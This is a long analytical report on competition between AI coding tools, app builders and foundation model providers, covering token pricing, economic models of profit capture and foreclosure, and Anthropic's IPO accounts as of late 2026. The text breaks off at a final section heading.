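# Competition among AI coding assistants and app builders, and who profits above the foundation models

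## The products, the companies and how money passes between them

AI coding assistants write, change and run software based on a person's description in ordinary language. Prompt-to-app builders also host the result, so a customer who can't read code can type a description into a web page and get a working application. Both run on foundation models, which are large AI models trained for general use. The few companies that train the best ones, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell access to them to other software companies and now also sell their own coding assistants.

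Many sellers work in the application layer, meaning they build products on top of foundation models, and they buy access to those models from firms that compete for the same customers. Gartner's *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum* calls the model providers' move into direct competition a defining shift of 2026, in a market it puts at roughly $10 billion a year. Whether application-layer companies can keep their customers and profits depends a good deal on how the products work and on who pays whom.

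### One request, from the prompt to the bill

Suppose a developer opens a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands, and starts Anthropic's Claude Code in the folder that holds a small web application. The developer types "add a login page". The model runs on distant servers and has no access to that folder. Software called a harness connects the two by giving the model instructions, files and tools and carrying out its actions. Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

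The harness begins by assembling a long text. OpenAI's equivalent tool is Codex, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by one of its engineers, describes what the text contains. It starts with general instructions, a list of tools the model can call (to run a command, for example) and a description of the sandbox, the enclosed environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. The user's standing instructions and the name of the current folder come next, followed by the user's request.

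Next, the harness sends everything through the API, a paid connection that lets other programs call a model. The provider's server splits the text into tokens, the units by which providers measure and bill model use. A token is about four characters of English. The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured instruction for the harness to carry out.

For the login page, the first response will probably be a call to search the project for code related to user accounts. The harness runs the search on the developer's machine, adds the results to the end of the text and sends all of it back to the model. Later responses might call for reading two files, creating the new page, changing the file that lists the application's addresses and running the tests. Depending on the settings, the harness may show a permission prompt, which asks for the user's approval,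 before it changes a file or runs a command. A program that works through many steps like this is a coding agent. The loop stops when a response contains no tool call, only a message such as "I've added the login page". By then, the edited files the developer wanted are already on the disk.

Each request in the loop contains the entire conversation up to that point. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* describes a smaller job, fixing one failing test, that takes five requests. If the first request contains C tokens and each later one adds d more, then n requests contain a total of nC + dn(n − 1)/2 tokens, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Providers reduce the cost with prompt caching. They store the processed version of the part that has not changed and charge a small fraction of the usual price to reuse it. Output tokens cost about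 five times as much as input tokens, because the model has to run once for every token it writes.

A rough bill for the login page might be based on six requests, with an opening text of 20,000 tokens, 3,000 new tokens in each later request and 1,000 tokens of output per response. These counts are only illustrative. The prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* for Claude Opus 5.5, as of October 2026.

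| What the developer pays for | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text, processed and stored in the cache | 35,000 | $5.00 | $0.175 |
| Earlier text, reloaded from the cache | 130,000 | $0.20 | $0.026 |
| Output | 6,000 | $20.00 | $0.120 |
| Total | | | $0.321 |

Without caching, the same work would cost $0.78. The cached bill would roughly double with Anthropic's strongest generally available model, which costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

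The maker of a harness does not set these prices but has considerable influence over the bill. A harness that opens twelve files to find the two it needs runs up charges for all twelve, plus a smaller charge for them on every later step. Switching models in the middle of a job also adds to the cost, because each model has its own cache and the new one must process the whole conversation at full price. This is a nuisance for companies whose selling point is a choice of models, since their customers can switch cheaply only between jobs.

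### Who gets the money

If the developer uses Claude Code and pays by the token, all 32 cents go to Anthropic, which has to cover the chips and electricity. Claude Code is a first-party product, meaning the company that sells it also makes the model inside it. Many users pay for a subscription instead, and the same requests then count against the plan's usage limits. Anthropic says its enterprise customers spend an average of about $13 per developer per active day, with nine in ten users staying below $30.

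Customers of an independent tool pay its maker, which pays the model provider for tokens. The maker's gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs such as tokens and hosting. Under a flat monthly fee, this margin shrinks as customers use more tokens. A customer who pays $20 and uses $15 worth of tokens leaves the maker a gross margin of 25 percent, but if the same customer starts running agents in parallel and uses $30 worth, the maker loses $10. Gartner finds that vendors are moving from per-user to usage-based pricing, which shifts the risk of heavy use back to the customer.

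With some tools, users pay the model provider directly for tokens. The user supplies an API key, which works like a password for an account with the provider. The toolmaker then has no token bill, but it also earns no margin on tokens.

Large companies often buy access to models through a cloud provider. Amazon and Google bill customers directly for the Claude models on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. In some other arrangements, Anthropic meters the usage and a cloud marketplace collects the payment. Google can therefore earn money from a customer who prefers Claude to Google's own models.

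The builders charge in credits, so customers don't see the tokens they use. DevTools Review's *AI App Builder vs AI Coding Tool (2026)* (2026) reports that Lovable, one of the best-known builders, gives about 1.2 credits as the typical cost of adding authentication, the closest equivalent to a login page. At $25 for 100 credits, that comes to 30 cents. This is close to the illustrative token bill above, but the comparison doesn't show Lovable's margin, since its actual token counts and the price it pays for tokens may be quite different.

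### The forms the products take

Code completion is the oldest form of AI coding assistant. As the programmer types, the tool suggests the next few lines, which the programmer accepts or ignores. Each suggestion takes one short call to a model, so it is cheap to provide.

An AI editor is a full application for writing code with a built-in agent, and the user can watch each change appear in the files. Terminal agents such as Claude Code work through typed commands, without the editor. A cloud agent runs on the seller's computers, so the user can give it a job, leave, and review the proposed changes later. This adds a small charge for the machine. Anthropic charges $0.08 per hour of running time for the agents it hosts, on top of the charge for tokens.

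According to DevTools Review, the main difference between prompt-to-app builders and all of these tools is who owns the environment. A builder runs the customer's code, and usually the database, on its own platform, while the other tools edit files that the customer can keep anywhere.

Each of these forms used to be a separate business, but now they are mostly different ways to use the same product. OpenChamber's *AI coding agents in 2026* (2026) sorts 36 tools by type and warns that several belong in more than one group. (OpenChamber makes one of the 36 and discloses this.) Claude Code is available in the terminal, in a desktop app, inside other companies' editors, on the web and in Slack, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the underlying loop as identical in all of them. Cursor, which began as an AI editor, offered a similar range in early November 2026, according to its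 home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*. If a company offers only a new way to reach an agent, a larger rival could therefore add most of what it offers.

### The companies in December 2026

Four model providers sell their own well-known coding tools. Anthropic has Claude Code. OpenAI offers Codex as a terminal agent, a cloud service and an editor extension. Google has Antigravity, an editor for directing agents. SpaceX, which gained the Grok models when it absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor in August 2026.

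At the end of November SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build", previously the name of the terminal agent announced in xAI's *Introducing Grok Build*. The terminal agent now runs on Cursor's harness, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Most of the evidence about Cursor predates the change and uses the old name.

Grok Build belongs partly to both sides of the market, because its owner makes a model but the product still offers other companies' models. These include models from Anthropic and Google, OpenAI's GPT-6 family and several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, subject to a licence. OpenAI had planned to withdraw its models after the purchase but reversed that decision on 2 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*).

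Other tools are built around offering several providers' models. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot is the largest established name among them. Cognition sells Devin, a cloud agent, and Devin Desktop, the editor formerly called Windsurf. OpenCode is a terminal agent that users can connect to the provider of their choice. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes a trade-off in how closely model and harness are coupled. A company that develops both together controls cost and can tune each to the other, while a company that keeps them separate can offer choice but is exposed to changes in access and price.

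Among the app builders, Lovable is aimed at people who do not program. Replit provides a complete workspace in the browser, with databases and publishing. Bolt has a relatively generous free allowance of a million tokens a month. The web-hosting company Vercel owns v0, which suits designers and front-end developers. Base44 bundles hosting and integrations for internal business tools.

The main dates are these:

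- June 2021: GitHub previewed Copilot, a code-completion tool running on an OpenAI model.
- 2023: Cursor launched.
- Autumn 2024: Replit, Bolt and Lovable released prompt-to-app builders.
- February 2025: Anthropic previewed Claude Code.
- April 2025: OpenAI launched Codex's terminal agent.
- November 2025: Google released Antigravity.
- July 2026: SpaceX released Grok 4.5, the first Grok model trained with Cursor, as reported in Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*.
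- 14 August 2026: SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor.
- 28 August 2026: OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, in OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*.
- 30 November 2026: Cursor became Grok Build.
- 2 December 2026: OpenAI agreed to keep supplying it.

### Commoditisation and three tests of lasting value

Commoditisation happens when rival products become interchangeable, which pushes prices down towards cost. Buyers who see no difference between two products choose the cheaper one, so sellers undercut each other until little profit remains. Customers benefit from the lower prices, but sellers need a way to avoid commoditisation if they want to protect their profits.

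It could happen to the harness, to the model or to both. Companies already give away a good deal of the harness code. SpaceX and the Chinese lab DeepSeek both published their harnesses in 2026 under licences that allow reuse, and the code for OpenAI's Codex was public by January. *OpenAI Gave Away the Loop. The Meter Stayed*, by rickhigh, describes this trend, in which the software is free but the charge for tokens remains. Free code makes a basic harness hard to charge for, though it does not prove that all harnesses are equally good. For models, Gartner leaves the outcome open. If the best models keep improving quickly, companies that own both model and tool may gain the advantage. If cheaper models become good enough for most work, the difference between products may lie in workflow and ease of use, where the independents have more of a chance.

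A company in the application layer can grow very fast by selling tokens for less than it pays for them, so fast growth does not show whether its business is durable. Three tests give better evidence.

One question is whether the company still has a margin after paying for tokens, including those used by people who pay nothing. Lovable's free plan, for example, allows up to 30 build credits a month, worth $7.50 at the price paying customers are charged. The margin also has to withstand competition from the model providers' own products. An independent toolmaker pays the provider's price for tokens, minus any discount, while the provider's own tool only has to cover the cost of running the model. This difference was part of the reasoning behind the Cursor sale. Cursor said that SpaceX's computing power would let it offer more capable models at lower cost.

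Another test is whether customers stay when a rival is as good, since a lead in quality may last only until the next model release. That depends on switching cost, the money, time or data a customer loses by moving. It can be very low for tools that edit the customer's own files. Claude Code can even read the instruction file that a project keeps for other coding agents, so a team can try it without rewriting its instructions. App builders are harder to leave because they run the live application and often its database, though some make it easier than others to take the code elsewhere. Lovable and v0 copy projects to GitHub, the main site for storing code, even on their free plans, while Base44 requires its $40 plan or above. DevTools Review describes a common path in which customers make a prototype in a builder and then move to Claude Code or Cursor once the application matters, so a builder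 that wins many customers can still lose them when they would have become valuable.

The remaining test is whether the company has a supply of models that a competitor cannot withdraw. OpenAI's models are still in Grok Build, but for three months whether they stayed depended on a decision by OpenAI, which makes the rival tool Codex. A toolmaker can partly protect itself by buying from several providers, training its own model, running an open-weight one or letting users bring their own API keys. But a second supplier may also sell a competing tool, and a spare model helps little if customers came for the one that was withdrawn.

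## Economic models of who profits, the model supplier or the application

A model provider that competes with its own customers can cut them off, but the conflict between them is usually over price. Economists have studied this kind of relationship since the nineteenth century, mostly in other industries. One firm makes an input, another turns it into a product, and what the final customer pays has to cover both. A numerical example helps show who ends up with the profit.

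Suppose customers buy Q = 100 − P coding jobs when each job is priced at P dollars, so they buy 40 jobs at $60 and none at $100. Each job costs the foundation model supplier $20 to serve. The application's only cost is what it pays the supplier.

### One supplier and one application

The supplier moves first and sets a wholesale price, w. The application then chooses its retail price, P, to maximise (P − w)(100 − P). It sets P = (100 + w)/2, halfway between the wholesale price and $100, and sells (100 − w)/2 jobs. The supplier anticipates this, so it chooses w to maximise (w − 20)(100 − w)/2 and charges $60. The retail price is then $80 and customers buy 20 jobs. The supplier earns $40 on each, or $800, and the application earns $20 on each, or $400.

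If the two companies merge, they maximise (P − 20)(100 − P) instead. The best price is $60, customers buy 40 jobs, and the profit is $1,600. Customers pay less, and the merged company earns $400 more than the two did separately. The separate companies did worse because each added its own markup and ignored the sales the other lost as a result. Economists call this double marginalisation. *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (Farrell and Weiser, 2003) traces the idea to Augustin Cournot's work of 1838.

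A contract can achieve the same gain as vertical integration, in which one company owns both the model and the product built on it. If the supplier sells each job at its cost of $20 and also charges a fixed fee, the application will choose the $60 price on its own, and the fee divides the $1,600 profit between them. Real contracts with volume discounts or a minimum spend partly achieve this, so the gain from merging is probably smaller than the example suggests.

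### Profit goes to the scarce layer

Now suppose many applications are interchangeable. They undercut each other until the retail price equals the wholesale price, so the supplier can set that price at $60 and keep the $1,600. If the models are interchangeable and there is only one application, the suppliers undercut each other until the wholesale price falls to $20. The application still charges $60 and keeps the $1,600.

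| Market | Wholesale price | Retail price | Supplier's profit | Application's profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, one application | $60 | $80 | $800 | $400 | $200 |
| The two merged | none | $60 | $1,600 (joint) | (joint) | $800 |
| One supplier, interchangeable applications | $60 | $60 | $1,600 | $0 | $800 |
| Interchangeable models, one application | $20 | $60 | $0 | $1,600 | $800 |
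| Both interchangeable | $20 | $20 | $0 | $0 | $3,200 |

The customers' gain is the difference between what the jobs are worth to them and what they pay, which here equals Q²/2.

Profit goes to whichever layer is scarce, meaning buyers have no equally good alternative, regardless of which layer did more of the work. A company could write an excellent harness and earn nothing from it if five others wrote equally good ones.

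### Switching costs and multi-homing

Few products are either unique or perfectly interchangeable. Suppose the applications are equally good, but a customer who switches loses time and effort worth $10 a job. The application that already has the customers can charge up to $10 above the wholesale price without losing them. The supplier's best wholesale price is now $55, the retail price is $65 and customers buy 35 jobs. The supplier earns $1,225 and the application earns $350.

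The same $10 can also benefit the supplier. If an application would have to spend $10 a job to adapt its harness to another model, its current supplier can charge $30 when rivals charge $20. The retail price is again $65, but now the supplier earns $350 and the application $1,225. A supplier can also charge $30 if its model is worth $10 a job more than the next best one. If that lead shrinks to $2, the supplier's profit drops from $350 to $78.

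Switching costs add less to a company's profits than they appear to if it has to compete to sign customers up. Sellers who expect to earn $350 from a group of customers will spend up to $350 on discounts and free credits to attract them. Generous free plans can therefore be a sign that sellers have already spent the profits they expect from locked-in customers.

Multi-homing, or using several rival products at once, lowers switching costs. A developer with two tools installed can pick the cheaper one for each job, so neither can charge the extra $10. An application connected to several model providers puts the same pressure on their prices. Both kinds of multi-homing are common in coding tools. The layer whose buyers find multi-homing harder will tend to keep more of the money.

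### A supplier that undercuts its own customers

Suppose the supplier launches its own product and still charges independent applications $60 a job. If it sells that product for $50 a job, an independent that matches the price loses $10 on every job, while the supplier makes $30. This is a margin squeeze. A simple test for one is whether the supplier's product would still make money if it paid the same wholesale price as its rivals, and here it would lose $10 a job.

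The squeeze also costs the supplier money. At $50 it sells 50 jobs and earns $1,500, $100 less than it could make at $60. When the first-party product takes a job from an independent, the supplier gives up the $40 it would have made on the wholesale sale. With the $20 cost of serving the job, the true cost is $60, so a price of $50 makes sense only if it brings in enough new business or pays off later. Farrell and Weiser discuss a version of this argument for telephone companies that charge their rivals for access, and remark that even distinguished economists don't find it obvious.

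The sacrifice may be much smaller for coding tools. If an independent tool sends only a quarter of its jobs to this supplier, the supplier gives up an average of $10, rather than $40, on each job it wins from the tool. The true cost of the job is then $30, so a retail price of $50 looks attractive. A toolmaker that buys from several providers therefore gives each of them less reason to avoid competing with it on price.

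A model provider can use subscriptions to squeeze independent applications without any visible difference in price per token. If the provider's $20 plan includes more use than $20 would buy through the API, an independent application paying API prices can't match the plan without losing money on heavy users.

### When a supplier gains from keeping rivals supplied

Foreclosure occurs when a supplier refuses to supply a customer that competes with it, or makes the supply worse. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) defines the term more broadly to include any use of market power in one market to restrict output in another. For a long time, many economists doubted that a supplier would want to foreclose a competitor.

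In the table, a lone supplier facing interchangeable applications already earns $1,600, the most this market can yield, so it would gain nothing by driving the applications out. Farrell and Weiser go further and argue that even a monopolist usually wants the products that work with its own to be good and cheap, because it can then charge more for its own. In their example, users value a game console at $100 if outside developers compete to supply the games, but at only $70 if the console maker monopolises them, so monopolising games is worthwhile only if it earns the console maker more than $30 per user. By the same logic, a coding tool that gets better results from a model makes the model's tokens more valuable, so the provider has a reason to welcome it.

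Farrell and Weiser then give eight exceptions, several of which apply to coding tools. The most important is that a company selling a complement can become a competitor. Microsoft fought the Netscape browser because software written for the browser might have come to run without Windows. A coding tool with many users could similarly steer them towards a cheaper model or help train a new one, as Cursor did with Grok 4.5.

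Bargaining creates another exception, because a provider can wait until a toolmaker has built something valuable and then demand better terms for continued access. The toolmaker may accept, but other companies that expect this will invest less. Farrell and Weiser also point out that managers don't always understand their own interests. In their experience, businesspeople are often reluctant to help outsiders compete with an in-house product, even when doing so would be profitable.

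Rules meant to protect access can reduce it. In one paper's example, a company earns $10 per customer by keeping its platform closed. Opening the platform would earn either $6 or $12, with equal odds, and the company can find out which only by trying. If it can close the platform again, trying is worth $11 on average, because it would either earn $12 or go back to earning $10. If it can never close the platform again, opening is worth only $9 on average, so it keeps the platform closed. A rule that forbade model providers from ever withdrawing access could likewise make them slower to offer it.

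### When a supplier gains from foreclosure

The argument for openness assumes a single dominant platform, but coding tools have several competing suppliers. *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (Ordover, Saloner and Salop, 1990) shows that foreclosure can be profitable even when suppliers compete. Suppose two suppliers sell the same input at cost to two competing applications. One supplier merges with one of the applications and stops bidding for the other's business. The remaining supplier now has no competition for that customer, so it raises its price. The independent application has to charge more and loses customers to the merged company. In the running example, raising an application's wholesale price from $20 to $60 would cut its profit from $1,600 to $400, even before any customers left for the rival.

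A weakness of this story is that it depends on the merged company committing not to undercut the other supplier. Once that supplier has raised its price to $60, the merged company could make money by offering $59, and the bidding could go all the way back down to $20. Hart and Tirole (1990) criticised earlier models for relying on such commitments or on simple per-unit prices. A company can go back on an announcement, as OpenAI did over Cursor.

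In a model by Hombert, Pouyet and Schutz, prices can stay high without a commitment. Every supplier has merged with an application, and the remaining independent applications pay well above cost. An integrated company that supplies an independent has a reason to compete less aggressively with it for retail customers, since a customer lost to the independent still brings in wholesale revenue. If another supplier takes over that wholesale business, the first company no longer has this reason and cuts its retail prices. Suppliers therefore hesitate to undercut each other's wholesale prices. Schutz (2010) reports a similar result for integrated firms selling an identical input, and finds it more likely when retail competition is fierce.

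This looks a lot like the market for coding tools, in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX all sell both models and tools. The main difference is the presence of open-weight models. Any hosting company can sell access to them without having a coding tool to protect. As long as these models are good enough for most jobs, they limit what the integrated suppliers can charge.

Whether foreclosure is profitable depends largely on where the rival's customers go. *Analyzing Vertical Mergers* (2020) gives two conditions for a merged supplier to raise the price it charges a rival. Many of the rival's customers must switch to the supplier's own product if the rival loses the input, and those sales must be profitable. If the supplier earns $40 on each wholesale job and $60 on each job it sells directly, cutting off the rival is profitable only if more than two-thirds of the lost jobs move to the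 supplier's product. If competition has reduced the wholesale margin to $5 and the direct margin is still $60, the share only needs to exceed one in twelve. But users of a tool that offers several models may choose another model, in which case the supplier loses the wholesale sale and gains no customer.

### What the innovator needs besides the innovation

These models assume that a product is unique or easy to copy. The economist David Teece argued that when others can imitate an invention, the profits often go to whoever owns the complementary assets, the other things needed to bring it to market, such as manufacturing or distribution (Teece, 1986). *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* describes two other parts of his framework: how well the law and the nature of the technology protect an invention, and whether the industry has settled on a dominant design. Before the industry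 settles on a design, staying close to users matters most. Afterwards, scale, low costs and the terms on which the inventor can get access to complementary assets matter more.

General-purpose assets, such as ordinary web hosting for a coding tool, cause little trouble because anyone can buy them. The difficult assets are cospecialised, meaning that the asset and the invention depend on each other. A foundation model trained to work with a particular harness is closer to cospecialised, and the model's owner is in a strong bargaining position.

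Harnesses, several of which are now public, fit the easy-to-copy case fairly well. Teece's framework would then imply that profits go to the owners of models, computing capacity, sales channels or customers' live applications. App builders own the last of these, but the maker of an independent terminal agent may own none of them, however well designed the agent is.

### What happened when earlier platforms entered their partners' markets

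Amazon runs a marketplace and sells on it, much as a model provider supplies toolmakers and competes with them. *Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018) tracked 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered in June 2013. By April 2014, Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of them, or 3 percent. It favoured products with higher prices, better sales and better reviews, and tended to avoid those that required sellers to answer many customer questions.

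Zhu and Liu then matched each product that Amazon had entered with a similar one that it had not. Entry led to higher sales of the product and lower shipping costs, but the original seller was 6 percentage points more likely to have stopped offering it. Sellers who faced Amazon's entry also cut their total product range by 24.1 percent relative to sellers who did not. Customers seem to have fared better than sellers. Matching can't rule out hidden differences between the products, though, such as Amazon choosing those whose sales were about to grow.

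App developers may react before a platform owner enters their market. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, treated Apple's releases as a sign of what Google might do on Android. They counted 31 cases from 2007 to 2015 in which Apple entered an app market, and Google entered the same market in 84 percent of them. They then studied three cases: flashlights, podcasts and Guided Access, a feature that locks a device to one app. Compared with unaffected developers, those under threat reduced innovation on the exposed apps by 5.1 percent and raised prices by 1.8 percent. They also updated their other apps more often and released more new ones. Developers of popular apps instead increased innovation on their exposed apps by 7.8 percent, perhaps to prepare for competition or an acquisition.

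Other studies found that entry by the platform owner helped. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* followed 6,620 Android apps and found that major updates became 9.6 percent more likely after Google released Google Photos. Research described by UCLA Anderson Review found that outside sellers' prices on the Chinese shopping site JD.com rose by 1.2 percent and their sales by 4.8 percent after the site introduced competing products.

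*Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) helps explain the disagreement by applying the same method to 22 of Apple's market entries between 2016 and 2021, with similar Android apps for comparison. After Apple entered a market, 22 percent fewer new competitors entered on average, and the number leaving did not detectably change. But the effects varied widely, and many markets showed none. Features that Apple built into its operating system affected pricing much more than separate apps did. Demand grew for apps that remained different from Apple's product, but not for its closest competitors.

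The last result is probably the most useful for coding tools. A general-purpose terminal agent is very similar to Claude Code or Codex, while an app builder that hosts internal business tools is less so. If the pattern carries over, the app builder is more likely to benefit when a model provider's advertising brings new customers into the market.

The findings from app studies may not carry over completely to coding tools. An app developer pays Apple a commission but has almost no cost per additional user, whereas a coding tool may pay its competitor for every job. The app studies therefore provide little evidence on margin squeezes. Apple also controls the store developers use to reach iPhone users, while an independent coding tool can reach its customers without going through a model provider.

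### Where the example fits coding tools badly

The example assumes that every job uses the same number of tokens, but a good harness can finish a job with fewer. Who benefits depends on how the supplier sets prices. If the single application in the first case halves its token use and the supplier keeps its price per token the same, the wholesale cost falls from $60 to $30 a job and the application's profit rises from $400 to $1,225. If the supplier can reset the price for this one customer, it will charge $55 a job, and the application's profit will rise only to about $506. Public price lists therefore let efficient toolmakers keep more of the gain, at least until their rivals learn the same techniques.

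Customers also rarely pay per job. Under a flat subscription, an extra job costs the user nothing until the plan reaches its limit, so the number of jobs does not depend on price in the simple way it does in the example. In the example, every company maximises its current profit, so a low price always means strong competition. In practice, a low price may mean that investors are covering part of the cost.

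The supplier's constant cost of $20 is another simplification, because it leaves out training, which a provider must pay for before it sells anything. If models became fully interchangeable and the price fell to $20, no supplier would recover its training costs, and some would have to stop training new models or find the money elsewhere. The price might never fall that far, because computing capacity is limited. If suppliers together can serve only 30 jobs, the price settles at $70 even when both models and applications are interchangeable, and the $1,500 of profit goes to whoever owns the computers.

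## Company accounts and prices: revenue, margins and who pays for tokens

Anthropic published detailed accounts for the first time on 26 October 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires from a company that wants to sell shares to the public. An amendment a week later added third-quarter figures. As Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, auditors have checked the annual figures up to 2025 but not the quarterly figures for 2026.

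Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, and revenue in the first quarter of 2026 exceeded the total for 2025. The quarterly figures below come from *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches fast-growing companies, with the first-quarter figure calculated by subtraction.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing cost per dollar of revenue | Operating profit or loss |
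|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $0.72 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $0.48 | $1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $0.58 | −$0.6 billion |

Early in 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). That figure fell quickly until the summer of 2026, when the company ran short of capacity and bought $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, at prices well above those in its multi-year deals. Another $2 billion of the third quarter's costs came from matching employees' donations. Excluding donations and share-based pay, the operating margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent the quarter before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

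Computing capacity appears to be scarce, and its owners seem to collect much of the profit. One of those owners is SpaceX, which also sells Grok Build. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX could reach $3.1 billion a month, although either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*).

### What a gross margin leaves out

The computing cost in the table covers both training new models and serving customers, so it gives only a rough lower limit on Anthropic's gross margin. Even if all of the third quarter's computing had gone to serving paying customers, Anthropic would have had 42 cents of each dollar of revenue left, before smaller direct costs such as customer support.

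Anthropic records the computing used by free users under sales and marketing, so it doesn't reduce gross margin, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an analysis by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. There is a case for this, since a free plan is partly advertising, but it makes margins hard to compare between companies. Suppose an app builder takes $100 from subscribers, spends $50 on their tokens and hosting, and spends $30 on free users. Its gross margin is 50 percent if it treats free use as marketing and 20 percent if it doesn't.

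Cloud marketplaces cause a similar problem. Sales through them made up 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and 48 percent in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), citing a Reuters report about an earlier draft of the filing, puts the marketplaces' 2025 fees at $351 million, or about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the marketplace's fee as a marketing cost. OpenAI counts only what is left after the fee, and has complained to investors that Anthropic's method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. If the 16-cent rate held in the first half of 2026, the fees came to about $1.3 billion, a third of Anthropic's sales and marketing spending in that period.

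Adding up the revenue of toolmakers and model providers also overstates what customers spend, because the money toolmakers pay for tokens is counted twice. If a customer pays an independent toolmaker $100 and the toolmaker pays Anthropic $80 of that for tokens, the two companies' combined revenue is $180. Most of the toolmaker's revenue in this example goes to Anthropic, so revenue is a poor measure of how much a toolmaker keeps.

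### Annualised revenue and actual revenue

Most revenue figures in this market are annualised, meaning the company has multiplied a recent month's revenue by twelve. For a fast-growing company, the result can be far higher than its revenue over the past year. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $80 billion at the end of October 2026, but its actual revenue over the twelve months to September was about $35 billion.

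Both figures are correct. Annualised revenue, the larger one, is a better guide to next year if the growth lasts, and actual revenue is what customers paid. It is misleading to compare one company's annualised revenue with another's actual revenue, or to divide a year's costs by a figure based on one good month.

### Claude Code in the accounts

Anthropic's accounts divide revenue by how customers pay rather than by product, so they don't show what Claude Code earns. In the first nine months of 2026, usage-based charges made up 79 percent of revenue and subscriptions, including both company and individual plans, made up the other 21 percent.

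The news site SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion less than a year after its general release. In February 2026, Anthropic put its total annualised revenue at $14 billion. If the two figures date from about the same time, Claude Code brought in a little under a fifth of the total. That excludes tokens that Cursor and other tools bought for the same kind of work, so coding's share of Anthropic's revenue was certainly larger.

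The filing gives one comparison of user spending. In the third quarter, Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5 percent of Enterprise users, who did use it, spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. Comparing an average with the top 5 percent exaggerates the difference. However, Anthropic elsewhere gives an average of $13 per developer per active day, which comes to about $260 over 20 working days, still more than three times the average for Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code.

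In its IPO filing, Anthropic credits Claude Code with having "shifted the market's understanding of what an AI system could do". The company also tells developers that its platform offers the same building blocks it uses for its own applications, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). If so, an independent toolmaker can use every technical part that Claude Code uses. It could still be at a disadvantage because of price or because Anthropic trains its models with Claude Code in mind.

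### Large customers and models that age quickly

Two customers each accounted for about 12 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or roughly $550 million. The draft filing did not name them. Some investors had guessed that the two largest customers were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which 程 finds plausible but unproven. If the guess is right, two toolmakers that compete with Claude Code provided almost a quarter of Anthropic's revenue that year, and Anthropic had a strong reason to keep supplying them.

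That reason had weakened by 2026. No customer accounted for more than 10 percent of revenue in the first nine months, and the five largest together made up about 25 percent. They spent around $8 billion, far more than before, but losing one would have done less damage.

Customers are not tied to Anthropic for long. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of future revenue under contract, less than eleven weeks of sales at the third quarter's pace. It owed $69.8 billion over the following twelve months under its computing contracts and leases. Many of its customers pay by usage and could move their spending as soon as a better model appears. According to Sacra, the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product.

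The filing also shows that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80 percent of third-quarter revenue (Lorica, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*). Lorica concludes that each expensive new generation of models has to create enough extra demand to pay for itself.

So far, most customers seem to have stayed with Anthropic while changing models. The 80 percent includes people who move from one Claude model to the next as well as those who arrive from OpenAI, so it doesn't mean that customers leave every six months. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, excluding individual Pro and Max subscribers, which means that the customers it had a year earlier now spend around nine times as much. Still, one weak generation of models would put most of Anthropic's revenue at risk within a few months.

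Competition from OpenAI may already have slowed Anthropic's revenue growth, which fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's, but he also mentions that usage may dip in the summer. Growth rates also tend to fall as companies get bigger, so a single quarter is weak evidence.

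Toolmakers get a new chance to bargain every few months, because the supplier with the best model keeps changing. But models are replaced so quickly that a contract covering only today's models, and not their successors, would lose most of its value within half a year.

Competition between models is lowering the price of a given piece of work, but the accounts don't yet show a model provider selling at cost. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. That is only about 3 percent of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5. Customers would have to give it two-thirds more work for their spending to stay the same.

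### What the application companies report

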